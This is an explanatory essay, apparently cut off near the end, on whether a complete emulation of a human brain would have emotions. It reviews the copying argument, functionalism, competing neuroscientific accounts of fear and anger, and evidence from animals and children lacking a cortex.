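# Would a complete simulation of the human brain, limbic system included, have emotions?

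## The argument and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for building a computer model of a brain, faithful enough that the model does what the brain does and for the same internal reasons. Researchers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, rebuild its structure in software and run it. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. The proposal still makes the old question of whether a machine could have emotions unusually definite, because the machine would be a copy of something that certainly has them.

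Suppose researchers scan the brain of a woman who is afraid of snakes and run a simulated copy of it, with a simulated body in a simulated garden. A snake slides out from under a bench. In a real garden, the woman would freeze and then jump back. Her heart would race, and for some minutes she would mistake every stick for another snake. She would also feel afraid. How much of this would happen in the copy?

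### The copying argument

People who expect the copy to be afraid tend to rely on three premises:

1. A brain's parts, the connections between them, the rules by which they interact and the inputs they receive together fix what the brain does.
2. A full copy preserves all of these. (So the copy has the same functions as the brain, fear and aggression included.)
3. To have those functions is to have the emotion. (So the copy has the brain's emotions.)

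Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give almost all of this copying argument in one paragraph. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes copying minds into other materials. They write that a simulation would replicate how single cells turn inputs into outputs. The simulated cells, joined into a network using microscope data, would then produce activity that matches the biological brain's. When the simulation runs, they write, the simulated brain "would experience sensations". That last step is premise 3, and they offer no separate argument for it. They place the debates about consciousness outside the scope of their paper and take it as an axiom that emulation will eventually succeed.

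The argument also depends on how "parts" is understood. A program contains no living cells, so premise 2 is true of it only if a part counts as preserved when something else replaces it and changes state as the original would have. Premise 1 then has to make the substantial claim that a cell contributes to the brain's activity only through how it responds, and that what the cell is made of matters only so far as it shapes those responses. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford roadmap whose definitions later writers still use, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) explicitly list a related assumption, that either a computer could in principle compute brain activity or any uncomputable aspects make no relevant difference to behaviour.

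### What "reproducing" an emotion can mean

The copy might reproduce the woman's behaviour. Its simulated body would freeze and jump back, and if asked later, the copy would say it had been frightened.

It might also reproduce her emotional state, the internal condition that the sight of the snake causes and that readies her muscles, speeds her heart, narrows her attention and makes the next stick look dangerous. The state's causes and effects define it, whether or not anyone feels it. The state can occur with little of the behaviour, as when someone stands rigidly still with a pounding heart. An actor can also produce the behaviour without being in the state.

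Or the copy might reproduce her feeling, meaning the conscious experience, what it is like for her to be afraid.

Sandberg and Bostrom make similar distinctions in their list of success criteria. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation responds, inwardly and outwardly, as one particular brain would. A "mind emulation" produces subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain's. They say it is not obvious whether meeting the behavioural criteria would also produce subjective experience, and they leave experience outside the roadmap's main focus. They add that the behavioural criteria seem to need no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas mind emulation needs at least the assumption that different physical materials can realise the same mental state.

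The role of premise 3 depends on what "emotion" means. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish the behaviour, without premise 3. If "emotion" means the emotional state, premise 3 is close to true by definition, because the state is defined by its causes and effects, and the copy has them. If "emotion" means the feeling, premise 3 is a contested theory of consciousness. Much of the disagreement about copied brains comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so.

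### Neurons, wiring and interaction rules

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when conditions are right, fires a brief electrical pulse. It passes the signal on mostly at synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases chemicals that act on another. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, uses a figure of about 86 billion neurons for the human brain, and the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives more than 100 trillion points of connection. The connectome, or wiring, is the map of which neurons connect to which.

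A map of connections is static, so to simulate activity, a modeller has to add interaction rules, which specify how a neuron's state changes with its inputs, chemistry and past. One of the simplest is the "integrate-and-fire" rule, in which a model neuron adds up incoming signals, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. More detailed rules describe how channels in the cell's membrane open and close to let charged particles through. Other rules describe how synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and how neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin, change the way neurons respond, often slowly and across wide areas.

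The copying argument works only if the simulation copies the rules governing the brain's activity as well as its wiring. Two networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their neurons have different thresholds or are in different chemical environments. Biologists have long had the complete wiring of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but have not managed to emulate its brain activity. Schons therefore says that an emulation must include, besides the wiring, certain cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes that activity makes to the wiring.

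The argument does not require an explanation of how the brain works as a whole. A central hypothesis of Sandberg and Bostrom is that, given a database of the brain's low-level parts and the "local update rules" that carry it from one moment to the next, its large-scale behaviour should emerge by itself. Nobody would have to program fear separately, because if fear depends on a circuit that no scientist yet understands, a sufficiently accurate copy of the brain contains that circuit too.

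### Emulation and simulation

The argument concerns emulations, and Sandberg and Bostrom give the word a fairly exact sense. Let *x(t)* be the complete state of a system at time *t*, *I* its input and *O(t)* its output. The system then runs by two rules:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*

*O(t) = g(x(t))*

The function *f* maps the present state and the input to the next state, and *g* maps the state to the output. For the woman in the garden, *I* includes the light from the snake, *x* is the condition of her whole brain, and *O* is the commands to her muscles and glands. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its version of *f* is the same function, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the inner workings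 match.

No copy of a brain could strictly meet this definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error at the start eventually makes the copy behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Under this standard, the copy can jump a few milliseconds earlier or later than the woman, as long as it does something she might have done.

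*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none.

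The same goes for fear. If the diarist often wrote about snakes, the model can produce a vivid page about them. That page is evidence about her and her diary, but poor evidence that anything in the model plays the role that fear played in her.

A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain. Schons recounts that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of biological time. They had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and had cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

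A definition based on inner workings must also specify the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from broad computational modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants expected to need a level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside compartments of each cell. A simulation could leave out finer details if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is insensitive to them. Lasers have this property, since equations for the light as a whole predict its behaviour without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If the brain also lacked it at every workable level, premise 2 would fail in practice, because no feasible model would be a full copy.

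### Functionalism

Premise 3 applies functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so that anything with a state filling that role has the mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to a mousetrap, which is whatever traps or kills mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger wish gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this account, a silicon creature with an internal state that did all this would be in pain.

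Functionalism differs from behaviourism, the older view that mental states are only dispositions to behave, because it defines a mental state partly by its effects on other internal states. A functionalist can therefore distinguish an actor who winces without being in pain from a person in pain who keeps still. Functionalism also differs from the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. On that theory, a thing without neurons would have no pain, however it was organised.

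Emotions were among the functionalists' examples early on. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and named aggression, along with hunger and thirst, as a basic state that we recognise in very different species by how it leads to behaviour and to other states. We would not call an animal thirsty, he observed, if its behaviour did not seem directed toward drinking. An octopus and a mammal might both be hungry although the chemistry of hunger differed between them. The step from octopus to software is longer, but it is a step of the same kind. (His phrase "whole organism" is worth keeping in mind, since the copying argument mentions only the brain.)

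Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, accepts that the hope of copying a mind by copying its wiring rests on functionalism, but doubts that functionalism covers enough of the mind. He finds it reasonable for beliefs, since a state that perception never caused, that never combined with desires to produce action and that never figured in reasoning would hardly be a belief. He calls the extension to motivational states and conscious experiences much more tenuous, and fear is both. However, his example is the experience of seeing something as green, which bears on how fear feels rather than how it motivates. Putnam's remark about thirst seems to hold up fairly well for motivation, since it would be odd to call a state a drive if it never influenced behavior.

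### The neocortex objection

The neocortex is the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which supports perception, language and planning. The subcortical structures lie beneath it. The amygdala is a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, at the side of the head, and takes part in learning about threats and rewards. The hypothalamus, a small region near the base of the brain, controls hormone release and influences heart rate, temperature, hunger and thirst. The thalamus sits above it and relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The brainstem connects these structures to the spinal cord, keeps breathing and heartbeat going, and contains many of the neurons that release neuromodulators into the rest of the brain.

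"Limbic system" is the traditional name for a group of structures between the brainstem and the neocortex, usually including the amygdala, the hypothalamus, the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus. Many textbooks still call it the emotional brain, but according to McGill's *The Quest for the “Emotional Brain”*, scientists today generally reject that label because some brainstem regions are closely involved in the body's emotional reactions, while the hippocampus has much more to do with cognition. *Limbic systems for emotion and for memory, but no single limbic system* also assigns the hippocampus and its circuit to the memory of events. An instruction to "include the limbic system" therefore leaves some doubt about which structures to simulate, and listing them is safer.

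The neocortex objection is that the most primal emotions arise outside the neocortex, so copying the neocortex leaves them out. In *The brain is not a computer*, Olkowski makes a related argument about consciousness, which she traces to the brainstem, the most ancient part of the brain, rather than the cortex. She also argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too bound up with the body for binary logic to capture. Copying more of the brain could answer the objection about location, but not the one about signalling.

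Copying only the cortex is a real option for researchers, so the objection applies to emulations they might build. Zanichelli and colleagues list as an open question whether an emulation should include the whole body, the brain alone, or only a region such as the cortex. Their working definition of "whole brain" requires at least 90 percent of the neurons. Even an emulation that met this definition could omit 8.6 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, including the entire hypothalamus.

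But the objection concerns only the scope of premise 2. It gives a reason to deny that a copied neocortex is a full copy, but not that a full copy would have the brain's functions. The brainstem's great age does not make it harder to copy in principle, since premise 2 requires copying its parts, connections and rules just as it does for the rest of the brain. The objection even gives the copying argument some support, because anyone who expects a copy without the machinery for fear to lack fear has some reason to expect fear in a copy that includes it.

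Critics of the argument for a complete copy have to dispute a different premise. Some deny premise 1 because they think that wiring and rules leave out something that affects what a brain does, or that the body also plays a part. Others accept that the copy would recoil from the snake for the same internal reasons as the woman, but deny premise 3. They think the copy would have every function of fear without feeling anything.

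## What counts as an emotion

Whether the copied woman would be afraid of the snake depends partly on what fear is, and emotion researchers disagree about that. Some define an emotion by what it does. Others reserve the word for a conscious experience, but disagree about which parts of the brain produce it. One influential psychologist thinks the brain constructs each emotion from bodily sensation and learned concepts. Which view is right would affect what someone building a copy should prioritize and what they should look for once it was running.

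### Emotions as functional states

In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler imagine aliens who are good scientists but have no concept of conscious experience, and who try to explain what people and animals do. The aliens can explain a reflex with just a stimulus and a response. To explain more complex behaviour, they have to suppose there are internal states they cannot observe directly, and some of these would roughly match what we call emotions.

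The aliens need such states because many things can frighten an animal and a frightened animal can do many things. Suppose there are twenty kinds of danger and ten ways of responding. Connecting each danger to each response takes 200 links. With a single state of fear in the middle, the aliens need only 30, twenty leading in and ten leading out. Adolphs and Andler call this a "fan-in, fan-out" architecture, and they think behaviourism failed because it had no such state between stimulus and response.

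This view applies functionalism to emotions and covers robots as well as people. Emotions in this sense are the same as the emotional states in the copying argument, so a full copy of the brain would have them.

Adolphs and Andler leave feelings out of their account of emotion for the time being, for several reasons. Feelings are a poor way to tell emotions from other states, since hunger and pain also feel good or bad and push us to act. Pointing to the racing heart and urge to flee that come with fear would distinguish it by those features rather than by how it feels. Researchers also have no agreed measure of feelings except what people say about them, so a science that started with feelings could not study infants, animals or people who have lost their speech. It would also have to start with consciousness, which is arguably the hardest problem about the mind. Scientists who study vision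 and memory already work without starting from feelings. They call a process visual even in blindsight, where people respond to things they say they cannot see.

One might object that feeling matters more to an emotion than to a memory. Adolphs and Andler accept that this weakens the comparison, but deny that it shows the science has to start with feelings. This seems right as a defence of a research strategy, but it has a drawback. Many concertgoers would call the awe they feel at a piece of music an emotion, yet it may serve no purpose in survival and may lack most of an emotion's usual features. In that case, Adolphs and Andler are inclined not to call it one.

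They also support the copying argument less than it might appear. They recommend a method, and explicitly decline to say what emotions "really are" or to predict whether a functional theory could explain how emotions feel. Their work supports the claim that the copy would have the woman's emotional state, but leaves open whether it would feel anything.

### Signs of an emotional state

If researchers exclude feelings, they need another way to recognise an emotion. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) proposes four features expected across different emotions and very distantly related species.

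Emotional states persist after their cause has gone. Flies, for example, stay restless after repeated puffs of air. Emotional states also scale, and stronger states can produce different kinds of behaviour. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant, but squirts ink and jets away if the threat comes closer. Emotional states have a valence, meaning that they are broadly positive or negative and dispose the animal to approach or withdraw. They also generalise, so a state that arises in one situation affects what the animal does in another. After being shaken vigorously, honeybees respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell.

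The woman in the garden shows all four. Her fear lasts for some minutes after the snake is gone, would presumably be stronger if the snake were closer, makes her back away, and extends to sticks as well.

In crayfish and squid, a handful of neurons can trigger a rapid escape, but Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, points out that these circuits are generally either on or off, stop quickly and respond to a narrow range of triggers. He also counts the power to take priority over whatever else the animal is doing as a feature of emotion. But he thinks emotions inherited both priority and valence from reflexes, so the two differ largely in that emotions scale in intensity and generalise across triggers.

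The test is not very hard to pass. Consider a program that stores one number, *s*, and updates it every second:

*s(t+1) = 0.99 × s(t) + threat(t)*

Any sign of danger raises *s*, which takes a little over a minute to fall by half once the danger has gone. If a high value makes a simulated animal move away from things, ignore food and treat unfamiliar objects as dangerous, the program has something like all four features, though few people would say it was frightened. Fruit flies also do well on the test. According to *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, longer periods of isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock produced larger changes in how flies moved around an open arena. Most of these treatments came before the arena test, so their effects had persisted.

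The flies are not a problem for Anderson and Adolphs's view, since they never claimed that a fly's state is fear as we know it. Adolphs has also said that the features are not necessary and sufficient conditions. But a copy of the woman's brain has to meet a stricter standard than the list. Her fear has specific causes and effects, some of them unique to her, and a state with all four features could still match it poorly.

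### A duplicate without a past

Adolphs and Andler claim that a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person would have no emotions if it had no history, even though it would flinch, sweat and say it was afraid just as the original would. They argue that to know what a state is for, we need to know where it came from, whether evolution, learning or an engineer's design. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a chemical burn that no dermatologist could distinguish from sunburn is still not sunburn, because the sun did not cause it.

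The philosopher Andrea Scarantino objected that Adolphs and Andler could not hold both their claim about the duplicate and their claim about the aliens. If a state's function is what it does now, the duplicate's states have the same functions as the person's, so it has the same emotions. If its function is what past selection favoured it for doing, the aliens could not have worked it out by watching how animals behave now. Adolphs and Andler answered that both notions are useful, and that without some history nobody could tell a working emotion from a malfunctioning one. A laboratory rat's fear of a tone does nothing for its survival, but we can recognise it as fear because of how fear helped rats survive in the wild.

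Scarantino seems to have the stronger argument here, at least for explaining what a duplicate would do and why. The duplicate's history might determine what its fear is supposed to do, but the fear makes it jump whatever that history is.

Researchers made the woman's copy on purpose from a brain that had evolved and learned, whereas the duplicate in this example comes into existence by accident. Adolphs and Andler accept an engineered history as good enough for a robot, and they say that even the accidental duplicate might soon qualify once it had interacted with the world.

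### Fear as a conscious experience

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for tracing how rats learn to respond to threats, uses the word "fear" only for a conscious feeling. *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (LeDoux and Pine, 2016) describes two systems. One, which runs through the amygdala, detects threats and produces freezing, a racing heart and the release of stress hormones, and it can do this without any conscious experience. The other depends mainly on the cortex and produces the conscious feeling. The distinction matters in medicine because a drug that makes rats less defensive may do little to reduce a patient's feeling of fear.

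*A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* (LeDoux and Brown, 2017) tries to explain where the feeling comes from. According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it. In the garden, the woman's visual system represents the snake, and her threat circuits trigger changes in her body and put her brain on alert. Cortical networks combine these signals with memories, her knowledge of danger and a representation of herself. She feels afraid when those networks represent her as being in danger. On this account, activity in the threat circuits contributes to her fear but is not itself the fear.

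On LeDoux's account, a copy of only the threat circuits would recoil from the snake without being afraid. This almost reverses the objection that the neocortex alone is not enough for emotion, because LeDoux places fear there. But a full copy would include the threat circuits, the cortical networks and the connections between them. If what matters about a higher-order representation is its function, the full copy would have that too.

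LeDoux and Adolphs disagree partly about words. Neither claims to know what a rat feels, and Adolphs (2016), in *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, agrees with LeDoux that when scientists write about a rat's "fear", readers tend to assume that the rat feels something. LeDoux would stop using the word for animals, while Adolphs would keep it and define it without reference to consciousness.

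Researchers disagree more seriously about what to measure. In *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain*, Adolphs and Anderson complain that the people with the strongest claim to be studying real emotion have the worst criteria for it, because they rely on what their subjects say, and subjects can describe a feeling only through the words and concepts they have. Relying on reports would be especially awkward with a simulated brain. An accurate copy would say it was frightened whenever the original person would have said so. People who doubt that it feels anything already expect this, so the report would not answer their doubts.

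Jaak Panksepp, who founded the field he called affective neuroscience, also thought feelings were essential to emotion, but he located them much lower in the brain. He held that the ancient subcortical circuits for fear, rage and several other emotions generate raw feelings themselves, and he relied heavily on experiments that stimulated those circuits in animals. On his view, a rat with an active fear circuit feels afraid without its cortex having to represent anything further, and a copy of the woman would above all need working versions of those circuits. The neocortex objection is close to what Panksepp believed.

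Adolphs and Andler object that a theory based on particular mammalian circuits does little to help us understand the emotions of octopuses, robots or aliens. This objection matters less for a simulated human brain, which would contain a counterpart of each circuit. A follower of Panksepp would find it harder to say whether a simulated fear circuit would generate the raw feeling of fear or only perform the circuit's other functions.

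### Emotions as constructions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016) that the brain constantly uses past experience, organised into concepts, to predict what is about to happen, guide action and interpret sensory input, including input from interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal condition. On her account, when the brain uses an emotion concept in this way, it constructs an instance of that emotion. She rejects the idea that fear is a kind of state already in the brain that something triggers.

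A pounding heart can be exertion on a treadmill, nerves before an exam or excitement on a date. For Barrett, the concept the brain uses is part of what makes the episode one of these rather than another, not just a label the person attaches to an emotion already under way.

In *Emotions Are Real*, Barrett describes emotions as part of social reality. She argues that physical changes, such as a widened eye or activity in a circuit for freezing, become an emotion only when people use shared concepts to give them functions they could not perform by their physical nature alone. Money is similar, since the paper and ink of a banknote don't explain why people accept it as payment.

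Barrett (2017) argues against functional definitions of emotion in *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion*. The paper is a direct reply to Adolphs, whose approach she regards as a version of the "classical view", roughly the view that nature divides emotions into kinds such as fear and anger. A functional definition locates the essence of fear in a particular job instead of a particular circuit, but Barrett argues that fear has no single job. Someone afraid of a snake jumps back, someone afraid of a diagnosis may stay up all night reading survival statistics, and someone afraid of the boss laughs at the boss's jokes. The bodily responses differ, as does what the behaviour achieves, and Barrett thinks these episodes belong together because people have learned to group them under one concept. Freezing has a biological use whatever anybody thinks about it, but whether it counts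 as fear depends on that concept.

The evidence on bodily and brain patterns gives her some support. Adolphs and Andler themselves cite reviews that found little consistency in the physiological or neural patterns for emotions such as anger and sadness. Adolphs has replied that the earlier brain-imaging reviews pooled weak studies and mixed different things together, and that newer methods have found patterns for some emotions. This helps his case, but perhaps only somewhat, because a pattern that distinguishes fear from anger on average could still be a poor match for almost every single episode of fear.

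Adolphs (2016), in *Reply to Barrett*, agrees with her that our criteria for sorting emotions are poor and that words like "fear" need revising. But he thinks she has changed the subject, because her theory describes emotion concepts and he is interested in emotion states. The difference is like that between a psychologist studying what people believe about planets and an astronomer studying planets.

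Adolphs argues that having the concept of an emotion is generally not enough to put someone in the corresponding state. If it were, depressed people could cheer themselves up by thinking about happiness. His best evidence is a patient known as S.M., who has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She can explain what fear is, say what would cause it and use the word correctly. Yet she handles snakes and spiders without showing any fear, and she did not learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant. She does panic when she breathes in carbon dioxide and feels that she is suffocating, so she has not lost every kind of fear.

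S.M.'s case is a serious problem for the view that knowing about fear in words is enough for being afraid. It is less of a problem for Barrett's theory, in which a concept has to predict bodily sensations and guide action. S.M. can talk well about snakes, but she may no longer have a concept of them as frightening in that sense. Most people both know about fear and react with it, and her case shows that the knowledge can remain without the reaction, though not which of the two we should call the emotion.

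On Barrett's account, a copy of the woman's brain would have emotions only if it included the concepts she had learned. An accurate copy would include them, because they presumably depend on the strengths of her synapses, as her memories do. A simulation with the right number of neurons but only average connections would lack them. The copy would also need signals from a body to interpret using those concepts.

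### Four hard cases

Suppose a dark disc expands on the ceiling above a mouse, like the shadow of a descending hawk, and the mouse freezes. As well as the freezing, Adolphs and Anderson would consider how long the state lasted and whether the mouse switched to fleeing as the threat grew. If it did, they would say the mouse was in a state of fear. LeDoux would say that its threat circuits were active, and that we do not know whether it is afraid. Panksepp would say it feels afraid. Barrett would say that, unless the mouse has a concept of fear, the fear comes from the people watching. A perfect emulation of the mouse would not settle this disagreement, because they already disagree about the real mouse.

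Suppose an experimenter shows someone a picture of a snake for a few hundredths of a second and immediately covers it with a pattern. The person reports seeing only the pattern, but their palms begin to sweat. LeDoux would call this a threat response without fear. A functionalist would consider the sweat alone weak evidence of an emotion, but if the picture also made the person more cautious in the next task, a functionalist could reasonably say that they were in an emotional state they did not feel. Anderson and Adolphs think there is some evidence that people have such states. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* similarly treats the conscious, bodily and behavioural parts of an emotion as often occurring together but able to operate partly independently. Barrett would say that the person has no emotion until their brain uses an emotion concept to make sense of the change in their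 body.

The unseen snake is hardest for Panksepp's theory to explain. If the fear circuit itself produces feeling, and the picture activated it, the person should have felt something. His defenders could say that the activation was too weak, or that the person did feel a flicker of fear but could not report it, which would be difficult to test.

An actor feigning rage is the opposite case, since he behaves angrily but may not be angry. A functionalist would look at how he behaves after the play. If he chats pleasantly with the stagehands, he was probably not angry, because anger would have lasted and affected how he treated them. Anderson and Adolphs note that the most convincing actors may work themselves into the real state by recalling an emotional memory. LeDoux would ask whether he felt angry, and Barrett would ask whether his brain interpreted his pounding heart as anger or as part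 of the performance. If the actor was only feigning anger, an accurate copy of him would be feigning it too.

Finally, a man whose colleague insults him at breakfast might stay angry until the evening without ever raising his voice. Someone looking only for outbursts would miss his anger, but it may show in what he notices and remembers, in his blood pressure, and in how he would react to another insult. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* defines moods as lacking a specific trigger, so his anger is not a mood by that definition, though some researchers might call it one. LeDoux would probably say that the man is angry only while he is aware of it, and so perhaps not while he is absorbed in his work. Barrett would expect his brain to construct the anger repeatedly over the day.

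Researchers could test this case on an emulation in a way they can't on a man. They could save the copy's complete state before breakfast and again in the afternoon, then start two runs from each saved state. In one run the colleague repeats the insult, and in the other he asks for the stapler. If the afternoon copy reacts much more strongly to the insult than the morning copy does, and perhaps a little more coldly to the request, it was already in a state that functioned as anger, although it had shown no sign of it.

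### What each account requires of a copy

A complete copy of the brain would contain everything in the middle column of this table except the bodily signals that Barrett's theory needs. The choice between the accounts therefore matters most for incomplete copies, and for what would persuade people that a complete copy had succeeded.

| Account | What must be copied | What would count as success |
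|---|---|---|
| Functional states (Adolphs and Andler) | The web of causes and effects linking situations, the central state, other mental states and behaviour | A state that persists, scales, has a valence and generalises, with the same causes and effects as the woman's fear |
| Conscious fear from higher cortical processes (LeDoux, with Pine and with Brown) | The cortical networks that represent the woman as being in danger, with the threat circuits that supply them | The copy consciously feels afraid; recoiling from the snake is not enough |
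| Feeling in the ancient circuits (Panksepp) | The subcortical emotional circuits, in working order | Activity in those circuits produces raw fear, whether or not the copy can describe it |
| Constructed emotion (Barrett) | The woman's learned concepts and the brain processes that use them, with signals from a body | The copy makes sense of its bodily sensations as fear and acts accordingly, as she would in that situation |

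## Where fear and aggression arise in the brain

The neocortex objection rests on a claim about where the most primal emotions arise. For about a century, researchers have tested this claim by removing the cortex from animals, running current through the structures beneath it, and examining people who have lost part of the cortex or of those structures. The behavioural results mostly support the objection, but it is much harder to establish whether an animal without a cortex feels anything.

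The early surgeons usually removed the whole cerebral cortex, which includes the neocortex and older tissue such as the hippocampus. An animal that can still snarl or play after that operation doesn't need its neocortex to do so, but if it loses an ability, the loss of the older tissue may be the reason.

### Rage in cats without a cortex

In the 1920s the physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cortex from anaesthetised cats. As the anaesthetic wore off, the cats appeared furious. They lashed their tails, arched their backs, unsheathed their claws and tried to bite, while their hearts raced and their adrenal glands released adrenaline. In *The James-Lange theory of emotions*, Cannon (1927) criticized the prevailing account of emotion and argued that emotional displays depend on the thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex.

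Cannon's student Philip Bard looked for the region responsible by cutting through cats' brains at lower and lower levels. The handbook chapter *Emotion* describes how cats without a cortex still produced the full display of rage, but after a cut through the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, they produced only disconnected pieces of it. The region that coordinated the display therefore had to lie between the cortex and the midbrain cut. According to teaching slides from Columbia University, the coordinated rage disappeared once Bard disconnected the back of the hypothalamus.

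Researchers called this "sham rage" because it lacked much of what normally goes with anger. Harmless stimuli could trigger it, and it faded as soon as they stopped. The cats did not direct it at anything, and some bit themselves. Anderson and Adolphs expect an emotional state to outlast its cause and to affect what the animal does next. By that standard, the cats had little of the emotional state of anger, although they behaved angrily.

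The cortex therefore seems to matter for anger even though a cat can display rage without it. It presumably stops a cat from raging at trivial things and directs its anger at whatever provoked it. Other structures restrain anger too. The rage is mildest when surgeons remove only the neocortex, and damage to the septal area, a small region in front of the hypothalamus, can turn a placid animal savage. Damaging the amygdala afterwards makes it tame again. The hypothalamus can produce an attack, but it does not by itself determine when the cat gets angry or with whom.

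### Animals that recovered from the operation

Cannon's cats had only just come out of surgery, and animals do much better when they have had time to recover. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) describes rats that lost their cortex as newborns or as adults. In an ordinary cage, a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them. They groom, swim, eat and defend themselves. They mate successfully with normal cage mates, though they leave out some usual movements and perform others oddly. Females that lost their cortex at birth can later raise a litter, though not very skilfully. Cats that lost theirs in infancy move about purposefully and can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

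The rats also play much as normal rats do, though some details differ. This is perhaps more impressive than the cats' rage, because a rat in a play fight has to keep responding to the other rat and can't rely on a fixed sequence of movements.

Rats can even learn to fear a sound without their auditory cortex. LeDoux and colleagues played rats a tone paired with a shock to the feet. Afterwards the tone alone made the rats freeze and raised their blood pressure. Removing the auditory cortex on both sides had no effect on this learning, but damaging the lower relay for sound in either the midbrain or the thalamus disrupted it. The signal evidently reached the amygdala from the thalamus without passing through the auditory cortex.

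In another experiment in *Emotion*, researchers destroyed neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats. The rats lost the learned rise in blood pressure but still froze. One learned state was therefore producing different effects through different pathways, much as in Adolphs and Andler's "fan-out".

These animals seem to have more than the outward display of emotion. They fight in self-defence, play with a partner and look after their young, so their behaviour fits their circumstances in a way that sham rage did not. The evidence for an underlying emotional state is still somewhat indirect, because most of these observations are of what the animals could do, not of how long a state lasted or how it affected other behaviour. LeDoux's rats had lost only their auditory cortex, so their result does not show that a rat with no cortex would learn fear equally well.

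### Children born almost without a cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other injury before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives. Many of these children die young, though with good care some live for years or decades.

Merker wanted to know what such children are like at home, since doctors mostly see them during medical emergencies. In 2003 he joined an internet group for their parents and carers. He read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 with useful observations. The following year he spent a week with five of the families, which included visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were aged ten months to five years.

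He found that they smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they were not. In play with a familiar adult, a child's smiles could build to giggles and then great excitement. The children preferred particular toys and tunes. Some could kick hanging trinkets to make a noise, or press a switch to start a favourite toy. Merker also cites a medical team led by Alan Shewmon, which examined four children with the condition and judged them all conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

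Merker gives particular weight to the children's absence seizures, brief lapses in which a person stares blankly and stops responding. Parents notice when a seizure starts and when their child "is back". If these seizures interrupt consciousness, Merker reasons, there must have been consciousness to interrupt. But the parents observe an interruption in responsiveness, and the dispute is about whether the child's responsiveness comes with any feeling.

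The condition rarely removes the entire cortex. Patches often survive at the back of the brain, on the underside of the temporal lobes and along the midline, and a sceptic could attribute the children's behaviour to these. Merker replies that the surviving tissue may be scarred or cut off from the thalamus. He adds that visual cortex survives more often than auditory cortex, yet the children usually hear better than they see. If the remaining cortex explained their responsiveness, they should see better than they hear. The brainstem's hearing pathways are intact in these children, whereas the injury often damages the optic nerve.

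This answer works well for hearing but less well for emotion. The midline tissue that sometimes survives extends into the frontal lobe and could include part of the cingulate cortex, which many researchers connect with emotion. Merker's observations are also better evidence about pleasure and distress than about fear or rage. Parents know their children better than anyone, but they have strong reasons to see a response in an ambiguous movement.

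The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that the children wake and sleep, respond to things and express preferences, but notes that it is hard to tell whether they have experiences when they cannot speak. It proposes checking whether their sleep has different phases resembling REM sleep, which people associate with vivid dreams, and non-REM sleep. This test seems rather weak, because the brainstem generates REM sleep and could produce the difference even if the children felt nothing.

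### Stimulating the structures beneath the cortex

Stimulating a brain structure with an electrode can show what it does without removing any tissue. Columbia University's slides describe how the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess stimulated the hypothalamus in awake animals. Different spots produced different organised reactions, each resembling a particular emotional state. One looked like anger and included a rise in blood pressure.

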